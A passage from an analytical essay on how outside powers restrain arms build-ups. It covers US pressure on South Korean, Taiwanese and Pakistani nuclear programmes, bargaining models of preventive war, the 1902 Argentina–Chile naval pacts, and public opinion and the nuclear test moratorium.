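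Before confronting Park, the State Department lobbied his suppliers. A French official told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would not object to a cancellation if the manufacturer, Saint-Gobain, recovered its costs. Canada used its sale of reactors to Seoul to press South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in April 1975. Canada also wanted a say over the reprocessing of any fuel used in its reactors. The United States claimed a veto over the reprocessing of fuel from American reactors, and Seoul accepted this. By the time the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked South Korea to cancel the plant, it would have struggled to find fuel to reprocess there.

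Sneider could threaten the funding for South Korea's power reactors, because Congress was treating cancellation of the French reprocessing plant as a condition for loans from the Export-Import Bank. He could also offer American support for talks on a reprocessing plant shared by several countries. On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, refused to cancel. Lho said that the French plant was only for study and research, that Japan was doing the same, and that cancelling would ruin South Korea's credibility with France. Sneider answered that South Korea was risking the loan for its second Kori reactor and possibly all future American support for its nuclear energy programme.

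Korean officials asked why Washington was singling them out when Japan was buying a much larger plant, and Sneider reported that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". American officials replied that Japan had a far bigger nuclear industry and was not on a military front line.

In October the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, told Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll that the plant was too small to matter. Ingersoll replied that a year's uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium. That was enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. Hahm called Ingersoll's point "devastating" and admitted that his government might have to cancel if Washington insisted. Lho nevertheless told Sneider again that cancellation was impossible at that stage.

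The reactor loans had not been enough by the autumn of 1975, even though South Korea wanted them badly. Two of Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's advisers thought that Seoul was partly bluffing, and they wanted to keep up the pressure until it faced the risks it was taking. On 2 December Kissinger approved stronger opposition, to be put first to the prime minister and then, if necessary, to Park. Wilson Center's *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976) shows that the ambassador reported progress on 14 January. Park ended the talks with France that month to avoid friction with the United States, according to a CIA report described by the Nautilus Institute. In December 1976, under immense American pressure, he suspended the weapons programme.

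If the CIA was right about his motive, Park gave way because of the alliance, not the loans. A State Department memorandum published by the National Security Archive warned that the plant could seriously affect Washington's ability to sustain domestic support for its security relationship with South Korea. Gerzhoy's theory would require both a threat of this kind and a firm promise, and the Americans were less able to make the promise. Lodal and Elliott saw that Seoul wanted a long-term nuclear guarantee that the United States could not provide, and that Seoul's basic reasons for wanting a bomb would remain even if it lost the plant.

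Park kept the alliance and South Korea's civilian reactors, and the country pursued nuclear research in cooperation with the United States. Fitzpatrick still classes South Korea and Taiwan as threshold nuclear powers, meaning that their civilian programmes would give them a head start if they decided to build weapons.

### Taiwan has to stop twice

Taiwan relied on the United States for arms, for protection against China and for the fuel in its power reactors. In September 1976 its government promised Washington that it would not engage in reprocessing. The Americans remained suspicious, and in 1977 they threatened to end nuclear cooperation, which made Taiwan halt related work and shut down its research reactor for a time. Taiwan did not keep its promise, and in January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear energy research institute, defected to the United States with information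 about continuing weapons work. Washington then pressed Taiwan to close the research reactor permanently.

In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller uses Taiwan to argue that a credible threat can stop a nuclear programme already under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. This may describe the 1970s, but it does not easily explain why Taiwan continued after the Americans had caught it once. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the threats and continued anyway, either because it feared abandonment even if it complied or because it thought it could keep its progress secret.

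Events between the two episodes gave Taiwan grounds for this fear. On 1 January 1979 the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing, and a year later its defence treaty with Taiwan ended. Its threat to withhold arms and reactor fuel remained strong, but its promise to stand by Taiwan if it complied had become less convincing, which raised *a* in the earlier calculation. Secrecy also made the threat less effective, because a government that expects to escape detection does not expect to be punished. The Americans needed an informant inside the programme before they could use their leverage again.

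### Pakistan becomes too useful to punish

Pakistan shows that an outsider can lose leverage over a state even while giving it aid. In April 1979 the United States cut off aid because Pakistan was building a plant to enrich uranium. That December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a base for supplying the Afghan resistance. The Carter and then the Reagan administration set the nuclear issue aside and gave Pakistan military aid, and Congress waived the penalties in 1981. From 1985 a new law made aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, and presidents did so until October 1990. By then the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. Pakistan had the means to make a bomb, and it tested several in 1998.

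By Miller's measures, Pakistan was highly dependent on the United States because it received so much American aid. But the United States also depended on Pakistan, and the Pakistani government could see that. Miller argues that Washington had to grant the waivers to win the war in Afghanistan, and that they do not show it had stopped caring about non-proliferation. Jayita Sarkar, a historian who reviewed his book, objects that a policy that always yields to other interests is selective in practice. Her objection is more useful for judging leverage, because a state building weapons has to predict whether it will be penalized. A waiver leaves that state equally free to build whether or not Washington was reluctant to grant it.

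Andrew Coe argues that American aid failed as a reward because Pakistan expected to receive it whether or not it stopped its arms build-up. Miller thinks a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked.

| Programme | What it needed from Washington | What Washington threatened | What it gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, mid-1970s | Protection, reactor loans | Loans and nuclear support, with the alliance in the background | The French plant, then the weapons programme | The alliance, power reactors, civilian research |
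| Taiwan, 1976–77 and 1988 | Arms, protection, reactor fuel | Nuclear cooperation | Reprocessing in 1976–77, though it broke the promise; the research reactor in 1988 | Power reactors, American arms |
| Pakistan, 1979–90 | Arms and economic aid | Aid, though it waived the penalty | Nothing lasting | Its programme throughout, and American aid until 1990 |

### When an outsider has leverage

On this view, pressure works only if the state building the weapon depends on the outsider for something it values more than the weapon. Macdonald notes that the American failures in Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya involved states that relied much less on the United States, so sanctions imposed by Washington alone had little effect. An outsider with little of its own to withhold can still matter as part of a group, as Canada did in South Korea.

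An outsider cannot use a state's dependence if acting on it would do the outsider too much harm. In 1945 Truman could cut off supplies to de Gaulle's army and lose almost nothing, whereas cutting off Pakistan in the 1980s would have damaged an American war effort. A law that imposes penalties automatically can make a threat more believable, but the legislature that passed it can also waive it. Sarkar doubts that the United States could press even its friends very hard after the early 1970s, when it needed Western Europe and Japan to help manage a troubled world economy. Miller disagrees and points to South Korea and Taiwan, and to American success in persuading France and West Germany to adopt stricter controls on nuclear exports.

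For pressure to work, the builder must also have no other supplier. Alternative suppliers were a serious problem in the 1970s. Before 1980 America's European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt. Miller finds no clear case of a European government backing such a transfer afterwards. The South Korean case suggests that the other supplier may be easier to persuade than the builder. France wanted little more than compensation for a commercial contract, while Park thought his country's survival was at stake. Even so, in November 1975 Kissinger's advisers worried that Seoul might turn to France for reactors as well.

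Finally, the target has to benefit from stopping. Miller (2019) recommends that governments make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and not withhold it until the target has also changed its behaviour on unrelated matters. Coe regards rewards and penalties as counterparts, since rewards raise the value of stopping and penalties lower the value of continuing. Both lose their force if the target expects the same treatment whatever it does. Kissinger's advisers had also considered a smaller reward, proposing as a fallback a moratorium on the French plant, which would have let Park retreat without an open defeat.

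These conditions are harder to meet together than separately. An ally depends on its patron most when it has no other protector, but the patron often protects it for strategic reasons, so abandoning it would harm the patron's own interests. West Germany needed American troops, for example, but the United States also wanted West Germany to be secure. Gerzhoy's threat would therefore hurt an ally most in the alliances where it has reason to doubt that the patron would carry it out.

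### Did these states want the bomb badly enough?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that leverage worked because the targets had weak reasons to build. Miller counts American troops as dependence, but they also deter an ally's enemies. States with American protection may have held back because they felt safe, and the threat of sanctions may have added little. Monteiro and Debs similarly argue that an ally sees little benefit in a bomb if its patron shares all its serious security threats and can deal with them. According to the Nautilus Institute's article, Park wanted nuclear weapons mostly for political and symbolic reasons. If so, his retreat is weak evidence of how a state that is arming because it fears for its survival would respond to pressure.

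Part of the reply is that protection often failed to remove the desire for a bomb. Gerzhoy counts 27 American clients during the Cold War and finds that 12 explored or pursued nuclear weapons. They include Britain, France, West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which hosted large American forces and American nuclear weapons. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017) also finds that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each took steps towards a bomb despite an American guarantee.

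The timing is also evidence against the sceptic's view. Dependence became a strong predictor of restraint only after Congress made the threat credible, although the United States had been protecting these allies since long before 1976. If protection alone explained their restraint, the most dependent states should have held back all along. In South Korea, the guarantee looked less reliable in the years before Park stopped pursuing a bomb, so his reasons for wanting one had probably grown.

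This reply is stronger for the programmes that Washington halted than for those that never began. As Macdonald observes, Miller mostly infers governments' views of American threats from their actions, and Miller concedes that he would have liked more evidence from inside those governments. A country that never started a programme may have feared sanctions, felt safe or had no interest in one. West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence because they showed an interest and then gave way, but all three could fall back on some American protection, however much they doubted it. A country building up its arms without a protector would lose more by stopping, so an outsider would have to offer it more.

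## The view that pressure leaves the motive for war in place

Sceptics think that warning a state against preventive war normally leaves its motive in place, because the state fears where its rival's build-up will lead and the warning does not stop the build-up. After the war scare of 1875, France kept its fourth battalions, and Moltke could have made the same case for war again. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, American pressure acted on the build-up itself.

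The argument applies the commitment problem to outsiders. A threat to punish the rival for striking gives the rival more to lose, but it does not make the builder's promises of restraint any more believable. If the build-up takes ten years, the outsider has to keep its threat credible throughout, despite elections and crises elsewhere, because the rival can strike the first time the threat looks weak.

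An outsider might promise to punish an attack whenever it comes, but the sceptics' best point is that such a promise can make the rival's future worse.

### A threat with no end date

In the earlier example, the rival valued a strike at 7 and waiting at 3.7, so a penalty of 3.3 on a strike this year was enough to deter it. Most of the 3.7 came from the 3 that the builder would have to concede from next year, because the rival could still get that much by fighting.

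Suppose now that the outsider attaches a penalty T to an attack in any year. Fighting next year is worth only 3 − T to the rival, and the builder need concede no more than that. Once T reaches 3, the builder need concede nothing at all. The rival is left with this year's concession:

1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

With a penalty of T, a strike now is worth 7 − T to the rival. The rival holds back only if this is no more than 1, so the penalty must be at least 6. Making the threat permanent has raised the penalty the outsider needs from 3.3 to 6.

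The first half of that penalty barely reduces the rival's incentive to strike. At T = 3, a strike is worth 4 and waiting is worth 1, a gap of 3, compared with 3.3 without any threat. Each unit of penalty makes fighting now less attractive, but it also reduces what the rival can expect later by nearly as much. If the rival thinks there is only an even chance that the outsider will act, the penalty has to be 12, which is more than everything at stake.

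These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the builder setting the terms after the build-up. In Powell's version, the rival makes the offers. Penalising the rival for attacking then does not change what the builder could win by fighting, so the threat needed stays at 1.5 whether the threat lasts a year or forever. The sceptics' case is strongest where a stronger builder could dictate terms.

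### How protection changes the builder

The same example shows how a warning to the rival can change the builder's behaviour. Suppose the rival can see a build-up before it is finished. Without an outsider, a builder that arms provokes a strike and gets 2 − 1 = 1 from the war. If it does not arm, the rival could still get 7 by fighting in any year, so the builder concedes 7 and keeps 3, which is more than it gets by arming.

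Suppose an outsider threatens a penalty of 3.3 for a strike this year. The threat prevents the strike, but it also makes the build-up worthwhile. A builder that arms gives up its income this year but keeps 10 − 3 = 7 from next year, which is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 today. A builder that does not arm gets at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

A permanent threat from the outsider, by contrast, gives the builder less need for its own arms, because the threat serves the same purpose, but also less reason to compromise. With a penalty of 6, the builder must still concede everything this year, but at 7 a strike is worth nothing to the rival and the builder can refuse to concede anything.

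Economists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a policyholder takes less care because the insurer will bear part of the loss. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued that the expectation of Western intervention did much to escalate the conflicts in the former Yugoslavia. Rupen Cetinyan objected that an expected intervention should mainly change the terms of a settlement. If everyone can see that a minority has powerful outside support, the government can offer it more, and the risk of war need not rise. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) sets out both positions and then presents a model in which one side also decides whether to arm.

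### Arming in the expectation of help

The model has a leader, which may be a government or a regional power, and a weaker challenger. The challenger first decides in secret whether to arm, at a cost *k*. The leader then makes one offer for dividing a prize worth 1. If the challenger refuses, the two fight.

War destroys part of the prize. An armed challenger wins with probability *s* and a fraction ℓ of the prize survives, while an unarmed one wins with a lower probability *w* and a larger fraction *h* survives. Meirowitz and colleagues represent the outsider's policies as changes in these numbers, not as moves by a player, and both sides foresee the changes when they choose.

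In an invented example, an armed challenger has a 45 per cent chance of winning and 60 per cent of the prize survives, so war is worth 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 to it. An unarmed challenger has a 10 per cent chance of winning and 70 per cent of the prize survives, so war is worth 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Arming costs 0.10.

If the leader were sure that the challenger had not armed, it would offer only 0.07. But then secret arming would pay, since it brings 0.27 − 0.10 = 0.17. If the leader were sure that the challenger had armed, it would offer 0.27, and the challenger could collect that sum without paying for the arms. Neither belief can last, so both sides end up gambling. The challenger arms with probability

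*q* = (*s*ℓ − *wh*) ÷ (1 − ℓ + *s*ℓ − *wh*) = 0.20 ÷ 0.60 = one third

and the leader makes the low offer with probability

*r* = *k* ÷ (*s*ℓ − *wh*) = 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = one half.

War breaks out when an armed challenger receives the low offer, which happens one time in six.

The table applies their formulas to several policies, changing one thing at a time.

| Outsider's policy | Challenger arms | Leader makes the low offer | War |
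|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Raise the cost of arming to 0.15 | 33% | 75% | 25% |
| Raise the cost of arming above 0.20 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Give aid so that 0.1 more of the prize survives any war | 44% | 43% | 19% |
| Give training that lifts only an armed challenger's chances, to 49% | 36% | 45% | 16% |
| Send inspectors who reveal the truth one time in four | 33% | 33% if they learn nothing | 8% |

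Humanitarian aid that both sides expect in advance creates moral hazard. It makes war less terrible, so the challenger arms more often, and war becomes more likely even though the leader becomes more generous. Meirowitz and colleagues conclude that such aid can defeat its own purpose.

In this model, a moderate embargo makes arms more expensive but does not reduce arming. The challenger arms just often enough to keep the leader indifferent between its two offers, and the price of arms does not affect how often that is. The leader does make bolder offers, however, which cause more wars. Only an embargo severe enough to make arming pointless brings peace. By the same logic, cheap weapons for the weaker side can make war less likely, and Meirowitz and colleagues suggest that Taiwan's discounted purchases from the United States may have this effect.

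Inspections lower the risk of war in this model because they reduce the uncertainty directly. The risk falls by half when inspectors discover the truth one time in four, and to zero when they discover it half the time. But the challenger arms as often as before, so inspections don't slow the build-up.

The model supports only part of the sceptics' case. In it, the expectation of outside help changes how much a state arms and how hard its opponent bargains, and these changes can work against each other. But no state in the model fights because it fears a rival's future strength. War results from concealed weapons and a refused offer, whereas the rival in a preventive war may know exactly how strong the other state is becoming. The results on war and arming also hold with many levels of arms if costs and benefits rise linearly. For other cases, Meirowitz and colleagues rely on numerical examples.

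The form of outside involvement also matters in their related paper, *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*. There, peace talks without a mediator improve the chance of peace at any given level of arms, but they also make disputes less dangerous to enter, so states arm more and there is more war overall. A third-party mediator can broker peace while keeping arming down.

### Guaranteeing the peace that the rival fears

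The sceptics assume that the outsider forbids the rival to fight and then leaves it to accept whatever terms the builder chooses. An outsider could instead guarantee the rival a tolerable share after the build-up. If the rival is sure of keeping that share, it has less reason to attack beforehand.

Suppose the outsider guarantees the rival 0.4 of the prize in every later year, the same share the rival could expect to win in a later war. The rival now gets that share without the losses of a war. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the threat needed falls to 7 − 4.6 = 2.4. If the guaranteed share is 0.6, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and a threat of 0.6 is enough. If the share is two thirds, the outsider needs no threat.

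| Outsider's policy | Value of waiting to the rival | Threat needed |
|---|---|---|
| Punish an attack this year only | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Punish an attack in any year | 1 | 6 |
| The same, with a guaranteed later share of 0.4 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| The same, with a guaranteed later share of 0.6 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| The same, with a share of 0.6 that the rival half believes in | 3.7 | 3.3 |

The builder can gain from this too. Guaranteeing the rival 0.6 leaves the builder with 4 from next year, worth 3.6 today, compared with 1 if the rival attacks. But a builder that already has permanent protection at a penalty of 6 expects 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it has no reason to accept less. An outsider that wants the builder's consent should therefore ask for it before promising protection, or make protection conditional on it.

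The main weakness of guarantees is that the outsider may not enforce them, as the last row of the table shows. If the rival sees an even chance that the guarantee will fail but expects the ban on fighting to hold, its later income is worth half of 6, and a threat of 3.3 is again needed to deter it from attacking. The commitment problem has moved from the builder to the outsider, which must still be willing to enforce the settlement years later against a stronger builder. A guarantee is easier to believe if the outsider has its own interests in keeping it, or if the settlement puts the disputed object out of the builder's reach.

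### Argentina and Chile arm over a border

In May 1902 Argentina and Chile signed the Pacts of May, ending a naval race in which each country was both building up its own fleet and facing a rival's build-up. They did so after British diplomats had urged them to stop.

The quarrel between Argentina and Chile began with a boundary treaty of 1881 that was hard to apply on the ground. Couyoumdjian, in *Venta de los blindados Constitucion y Libertad*, writes that the two countries' experts, Francisco Moreno and Diego Barros Arana, disagreed about where the line ran through the Andes. The countries also disputed the Puna de Atacama, a high desert that Chile had taken after defeating Bolivia and Peru in the War of the Pacific and that Bolivia then ceded to Argentina. Bóveda, in *Las maniobras navales de 1902*, adds that prestige and leadership of the continent were at stake as well as territory.

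By the middle of 1898, war between Argentina and Chile seemed close. The two governments agreed to submit most of the Andean boundary to the arbitration of the British Crown, and the American minister in Buenos Aires settled the dispute over the Puna. This calmed matters only briefly. The arbitration took longer than expected, Argentine troops and police appeared in areas that Chile claimed, and a protocol of December 1900 against further provocations failed to restore trust.

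Both countries kept buying warships. Garay (2012) reports in *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)* that President Julio Roca of Argentina told the Chilean envoy he would buy two ships for every one Chile bought. After a round of buying in 1900, the fleets were about equal in tonnage, but Argentina had four armoured ships to Chile's two.

In January 1902 the Chilean Congress passed a secret law to pay for catching up. The next month the government ordered two battleships of 11,800 tons from British yards, the *Constitución* from Armstrong and the *Libertad* from Vickers, for delivery in eighteen months. According to Couyoumdjian, Argentina responded by ordering two armoured ships of 8,000 tons, the *Moreno* and the *Rivadavia*, from the Ansaldo yard in Genoa. Garay dates the Argentine orders before the Chilean ones. When Chile complained to Italy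 about the sale, the Italian government offered to sell Chile similar ships.

### The bankers and the Foreign Office

The proposal for British pressure came from the Argentine financier Ernesto Tornquist. In March 1902 he asked Barings and Rothschilds, the London bankers of the Argentine and Chilean governments, to persuade the Foreign Office to use its influence to get both countries to cancel their naval orders. The banks had lent heavily to the two states and, in Garay's account, feared that both would default. A war would also have disrupted British exports to the region and imports of raw materials from it.

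The Foreign Office instructed its ministers in Santiago and Buenos Aires, Gerard Lowther and William Barrington, to sound out the two governments. Both were willing in principle, but Couyoumdjian reports that they would not agree on ships until they had settled their underlying differences. As the sceptics would expect, neither country would give up battleships while it still feared what the other might do with a stronger fleet.

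The negotiations then moved quickly. The Argentine press became more favourable, and a new Chilean foreign minister and a new Argentine envoy replaced two men who distrusted each other. The new minister and envoy signed the main agreements in Santiago on 28 May.

A preliminary act addressed the fears behind the race. Chile had worried that Argentina would side with Peru and Bolivia, which still had claims from the War of the Pacific, and Argentina had worried about further Chilean expansion. Argentina promised to stay out of the Pacific dispute, and Chile said it had no intention of expanding except under existing treaties or later agreements arising from them. In Garay's reading, Argentina recognised the Pacific coast as Chile's sphere of influence at the expense of Peru and Bolivia, which lost hope of a strong ally.

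A general treaty of arbitration made the British government the judge of any future dispute. The naval convention cancelled the purchase of the ships under construction and committed both countries to negotiate a reasonable equivalence between their fleets. For five years neither could increase its naval armaments, except for coastal defences, without giving the other eighteen months' notice.

The notice period was as long as the time Armstrong and Vickers were given to build the Chilean battleships. A government that received notice could order ships and expect them at about the same time as its rival's, so neither side could gain a sudden lead. The notice requirement addresses the commitment problem more directly than a promise of restraint does, because it limits how fast the balance can shift.

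Critics in both countries attacked the pacts, and a further act of 10 July clarified that equivalence did not require selling ships. Edward VII gave his award on the Andean boundary on 20 November 1902, dividing the disputed land between the two countries. An agreement of 9 January 1903 then settled the naval details. Both countries would sell their unfinished ships and could never add them to their fleets. Until the ships were sold, the British king would hold them and could release them only with the consent of both governments. Chile would disarm the battleship *Capitán Prat*, and Argentina would disarm the armoured cruisers *Garibaldi* and *Pueyrredón*. Each country had to give eighteen months' notice before rearming.

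Writers disagree about which navy the pacts left stronger. The encyclopedia article *May Pacts (1902)* describes rough parity, while Garay thinks the pacts confirmed Argentina's superiority at sea. In June 1902 the British minister in Santiago sent home a comparison that rated the Chilean fleet as weaker in numbers and quality, though better crews partly offset this. If Argentina kept a lead, Chile accepted a weaker navy in return for security on the Pacific side. That exchange resembles the model's guaranteed share, which can satisfy a rival even when it is smaller than what the rival could win today.

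### Britain buys the battleships

Selling the ships took most of 1903 and showed that Britain, as their guardian, had its own interest in who bought them. The London merchant house of Antony Gibbs tried to sell the Chilean pair at cost, about £2.1 million. When it approached Russia, Japan and Germany in February, Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, asked it to stop. The Foreign Office agreed that Chile must not let the ships pass to a power that might cause Britain difficulties. Prince Louis of Battenberg, the director of naval intelligence, threatened to use the king's veto against a sale to Russia.

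In April Selborne proposed paying £1.5 million in instalments, and Chile refused. By the autumn Russia and Japan were close to war. Japan, Britain's ally since January 1902, offered £1.6 million. In late November Gibbs heard that Russia was offering £1.76 million in cash. Within days the firm had bought the ships from Chile for £1.8 million and arranged to sell them to the Admiralty for £1.875 million. Japan bought the two Argentine ships.

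Chile recovered most of its money but lost about £300,000 on the ships, while Britain kept two battleships away from Russia. Britain's self-interest probably made it a more reliable custodian. It had bankers and exporters who wanted peace in South America, and naval reasons to care where the ships went. But the pacts did not oblige Britain to fight a country that broke them.

### Empty treasuries or British pressure

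Argentina and Chile may have stopped their arms race because they could no longer pay for it. In 1898 Chile had tried and failed to borrow in London and Berlin. In April 1902 its government told Congress that it could not get a loan on reasonable terms for the new battleships, and asked to use the fund set aside to back the currency. It did get a small loan of £500,000, but at 7 per cent interest, compared with a little over 5 per cent in 1896. Garay describes both treasuries as close to collapse and thinks the cost of the race defeated the hardliners in both countries. President Roca attributed the end of the race to the two countries' weakened credit.

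This explanation is hard to separate from outside pressure, because the lenders were outsiders too. Some German banks were ready to lend to Chile if Hermann Fischer, their adviser in Valparaíso, approved. Couyoumdjian reports that Fischer advised against the loan because Chile would spend the money on arms and make war more likely. Foreign banks therefore had leverage over both countries that were building up arms. They withheld credit to protect themselves, so they did not have to convince anyone that their refusal was serious.

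British diplomacy looks less decisive. The Foreign Office acted only after the bankers asked it to, and there is no sign that it threatened either country. It helped by bringing the two governments to negotiate and by providing a judge and custodian whom both would accept.

But shortage of money does not explain everything. Chile ordered its battleships four years after its loans had begun to fail. And a government that can no longer afford to keep up may conclude that it should fight before it falls behind, as Eisenhower feared in his letter to Dulles. Lack of money was a reason for both countries to stop racing, but each still needed assurance that the other would not start again. The notice period and the custody of the ships were meant to provide it.

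In 1898 the two countries agreed to arbitration over the border but did not address their fleets or their fears about the Pacific, and the arms race resumed. In 1902 they dealt with all three together, and the race ended. This fits the view that pressure alone leaves the motive for war in place, but their credit was also worse by 1902, so the comparison doesn't show whether the broader agreement or the financial pressure ended the race.

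### Brazil starts the next race

The naval limits did not bind Brazil, whose fleet had fallen behind those of its neighbours. In 1904 it adopted a large warship-building programme, which it later changed to include dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship that made older ones obsolete. Garay finds that Argentina decided in 1905 to respond, and that by 1906 Argentines were looking forward to the end of the limits agreed with Chile. President José Figueroa Alcorta said that Argentina could not let another South American country overtake it at sea. In 1908 war between Argentina and Brazil seemed imminent.

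Argentina ordered two dreadnoughts in 1910 and gave them the names of the ships it had sold, *Moreno* and *Rivadavia*. Chile ordered two from Britain the same year, though it received only one, after the First World War. Money had evidently become available again. The agreement between Argentina and Chile had not restrained Brazil, and once Brazil began to build, they gave up their own limits.

Even so, the new ships did not bring back the old danger between Argentina and Chile. The two countries had a settled border and a treaty for future disputes, and Chile spent much of the following decade proposing closer cooperation with both its neighbours. Although the return of credit helps explain the renewed arms build-up, the settlement better explains why the fear of war did not return.

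### The protests of 1935

When Germany rearmed in the 1930s, other governments protested without offering a settlement or threatening a penalty. On 16 March 1935 Adolf Hitler announced conscription and a peacetime army of 36 divisions, openly breaching the Treaty of Versailles. Britain protested two days later, and in the same note asked whether he was still willing to receive British ministers for talks. France and Italy also protested. In April the three governments met at Stresa and declared that they opposed breaches of treaties, and the Council of the League of Nations condemned the German decision.

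Germany continued to rearm because doing so lost it nothing it needed. The protests also gave France, the rival with most to fear, no assurance about its position once the new German divisions were ready. The terms of 1902 probably would not have restrained Hitler, who wanted a larger army, whereas Argentina and Chile had wanted to stop arming if they could do so safely. Britain also undercut its own protest in June by signing a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35 per cent of British tonnage, far beyond the limits of Versailles. Hitler renounced that agreement in April 1939.

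## The view that public opinion can restrain an arms build-up

A fourth view of outside pressure is that citizens, scientists and foreign publics can make a weapon so politically damaging that leaders limit it, even when no other government threatens force. A government needs votes, scientists who will work for it, buyers for its country's exports and some goodwill abroad, and ordinary people can withhold these. By contrast, the governments that protested against German rearmament in 1935 withheld nothing that Germany needed.

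Most of this pressure falls on the state building up its arms rather than on its rival. Campaigners have opposed nuclear tests since the 1950s, so there is a long record of what they can achieve.

### At home, abroad and through shared beliefs

Citizens can most directly oppose an arms build-up by pressing their own government. They publicise a danger, win over voters and make leaders defend a policy that officials had settled among themselves. During the 1956 American presidential campaign, for example, the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped persuade the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, to make ending nuclear testing one of his main issues.

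Citizens whose own government ignores them can look for help abroad. Keck and Sikkink (1998) described this route in *Activists beyond Borders*, their study of cross-border campaign networks, and it became known as the boomerang. As E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises it, local activists turn to international organisations, which rally foreign governments or international bodies to press the activists' government. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that start with international groups, which bring in local partners when they meet a blockage themselves.

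These networks have no troops and no loans to withhold, so they depend on information. In her lecture *From Santiago to Seattle* (2000), which Taylor Boas summarised for the Carnegie Endowment, Kathryn Sikkink argued that new technology speeds campaigns up but does not start them. Activists against slavery in the nineteenth century ran the same kind of campaign by post and telegraph.

A third way public opinion can restrain leaders is through norms, or shared standards of right and wrong. If enough people come to regard a weapon as abhorrent, leaders find it hard to use or justify, even without protests. The leading example is the nuclear taboo, which the political scientist Nina Tannenwald defines in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first.

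### What the nuclear taboo forbids

The nuclear taboo is the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, as distinct from the fact that nobody has used them in war since 1945. Tannenwald calls it a taboo because people see a clear line, expect terrible consequences if anyone crosses it, and call it a taboo themselves. It is not a law, and it allows the nuclear powers to own the weapons and prepare to use them.

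In her account, the taboo grew in four ways. Campaigners pressed governments. States denounced weapons that gave an adversary an advantage, as the Soviet Union did through the Stockholm petition of 1950, which 500 million people signed. Some leaders held back out of conscience or because they doubted the weapons had any military use. Each year without nuclear war also strengthened the custom of restraint.

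Her best evidence is that the American government tried to remove the taboo and failed. In October 1953 Secretary of State Dulles told the National Security Council that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". The Eisenhower administration worked nuclear weapons into the plans of every armed service and argued publicly that small ones were much like other weapons. In May 1957 Dulles admitted that world opinion was still not ready for the use of nuclear weapons in local wars. The United States would hardly have spent years resisting the taboo if it had only reflected what powerful states wanted.

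It is harder to say how much protest contributed to the taboo. Dulles was already complaining of it in 1953, a year before the mass movement against nuclear weapons took off. Tannenwald traces the taboo's beginnings partly to President Truman, who put the bombs under civilian control, and to a United Nations commission that in 1948 classed them with chemical and biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction. The taboo also did not stop leaders from considering nuclear war. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025), Eisenhower's administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War, and during the Berlin crisis of 1961 advisers gave President Kennedy a plan whose last phase was general nuclear war.

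The taboo against using nuclear weapons did even less to limit arsenals. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) charts the number of warheads in the world. The American stockpile grew until about 1966 and the Soviet stockpile until about 1985, long after the taboo had taken hold. The taboo may deter a rival from a preventive nuclear strike, but the country building up its arsenal can still add warheads.

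### Fallout and the moratorium of 1958

Campaigners had more success against testing, which harmed people in peacetime. Explosions in the atmosphere scattered radioactive fallout around the globe. By July 1953 scientists had detected strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. The large hydrogen bomb tests of 1954 and 1955 alarmed people far more, and protest spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan.

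In 1957 Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE. Forty-eight prominent Americans signed its first newspaper advertisement, which called on all countries to stop nuclear testing immediately. Albert Schweitzer, the physician and missionary, made the same appeal by radio. In Britain, marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

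At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally halting its nuclear tests. According to the National Security Archive, this put Washington under great political pressure. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to hold a conference of scientists in Geneva on how to detect secret tests. That August Eisenhower's advisers brought him enthusiastic reports of new thermonuclear weapons. He replied that the weapons were tremendously powerful, but that world opinion was more powerful in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. By November all three nuclear powers had stopped testing.

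In *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, the historian Lawrence Wittner calls public concern a key factor in this moratorium. Eisenhower's remark supports him, and so does the timing, since the Cuban missile crisis was still four years away. But according to the National Security Archive, American officials were also concerned about pressure from allies, the state of the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of the bomb to more countries.

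The Soviet government also exploited the protests. An American disarmament official, quoted in ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), thought the Soviets did not want the permanent ban they were proposing in 1957 and kept pushing for it because they knew the Americans would refuse. If he was right, Soviet diplomacy and public protest are not competing explanations, since an offer made for propaganda could embarrass Washington only because so many people already wanted the tests to stop.

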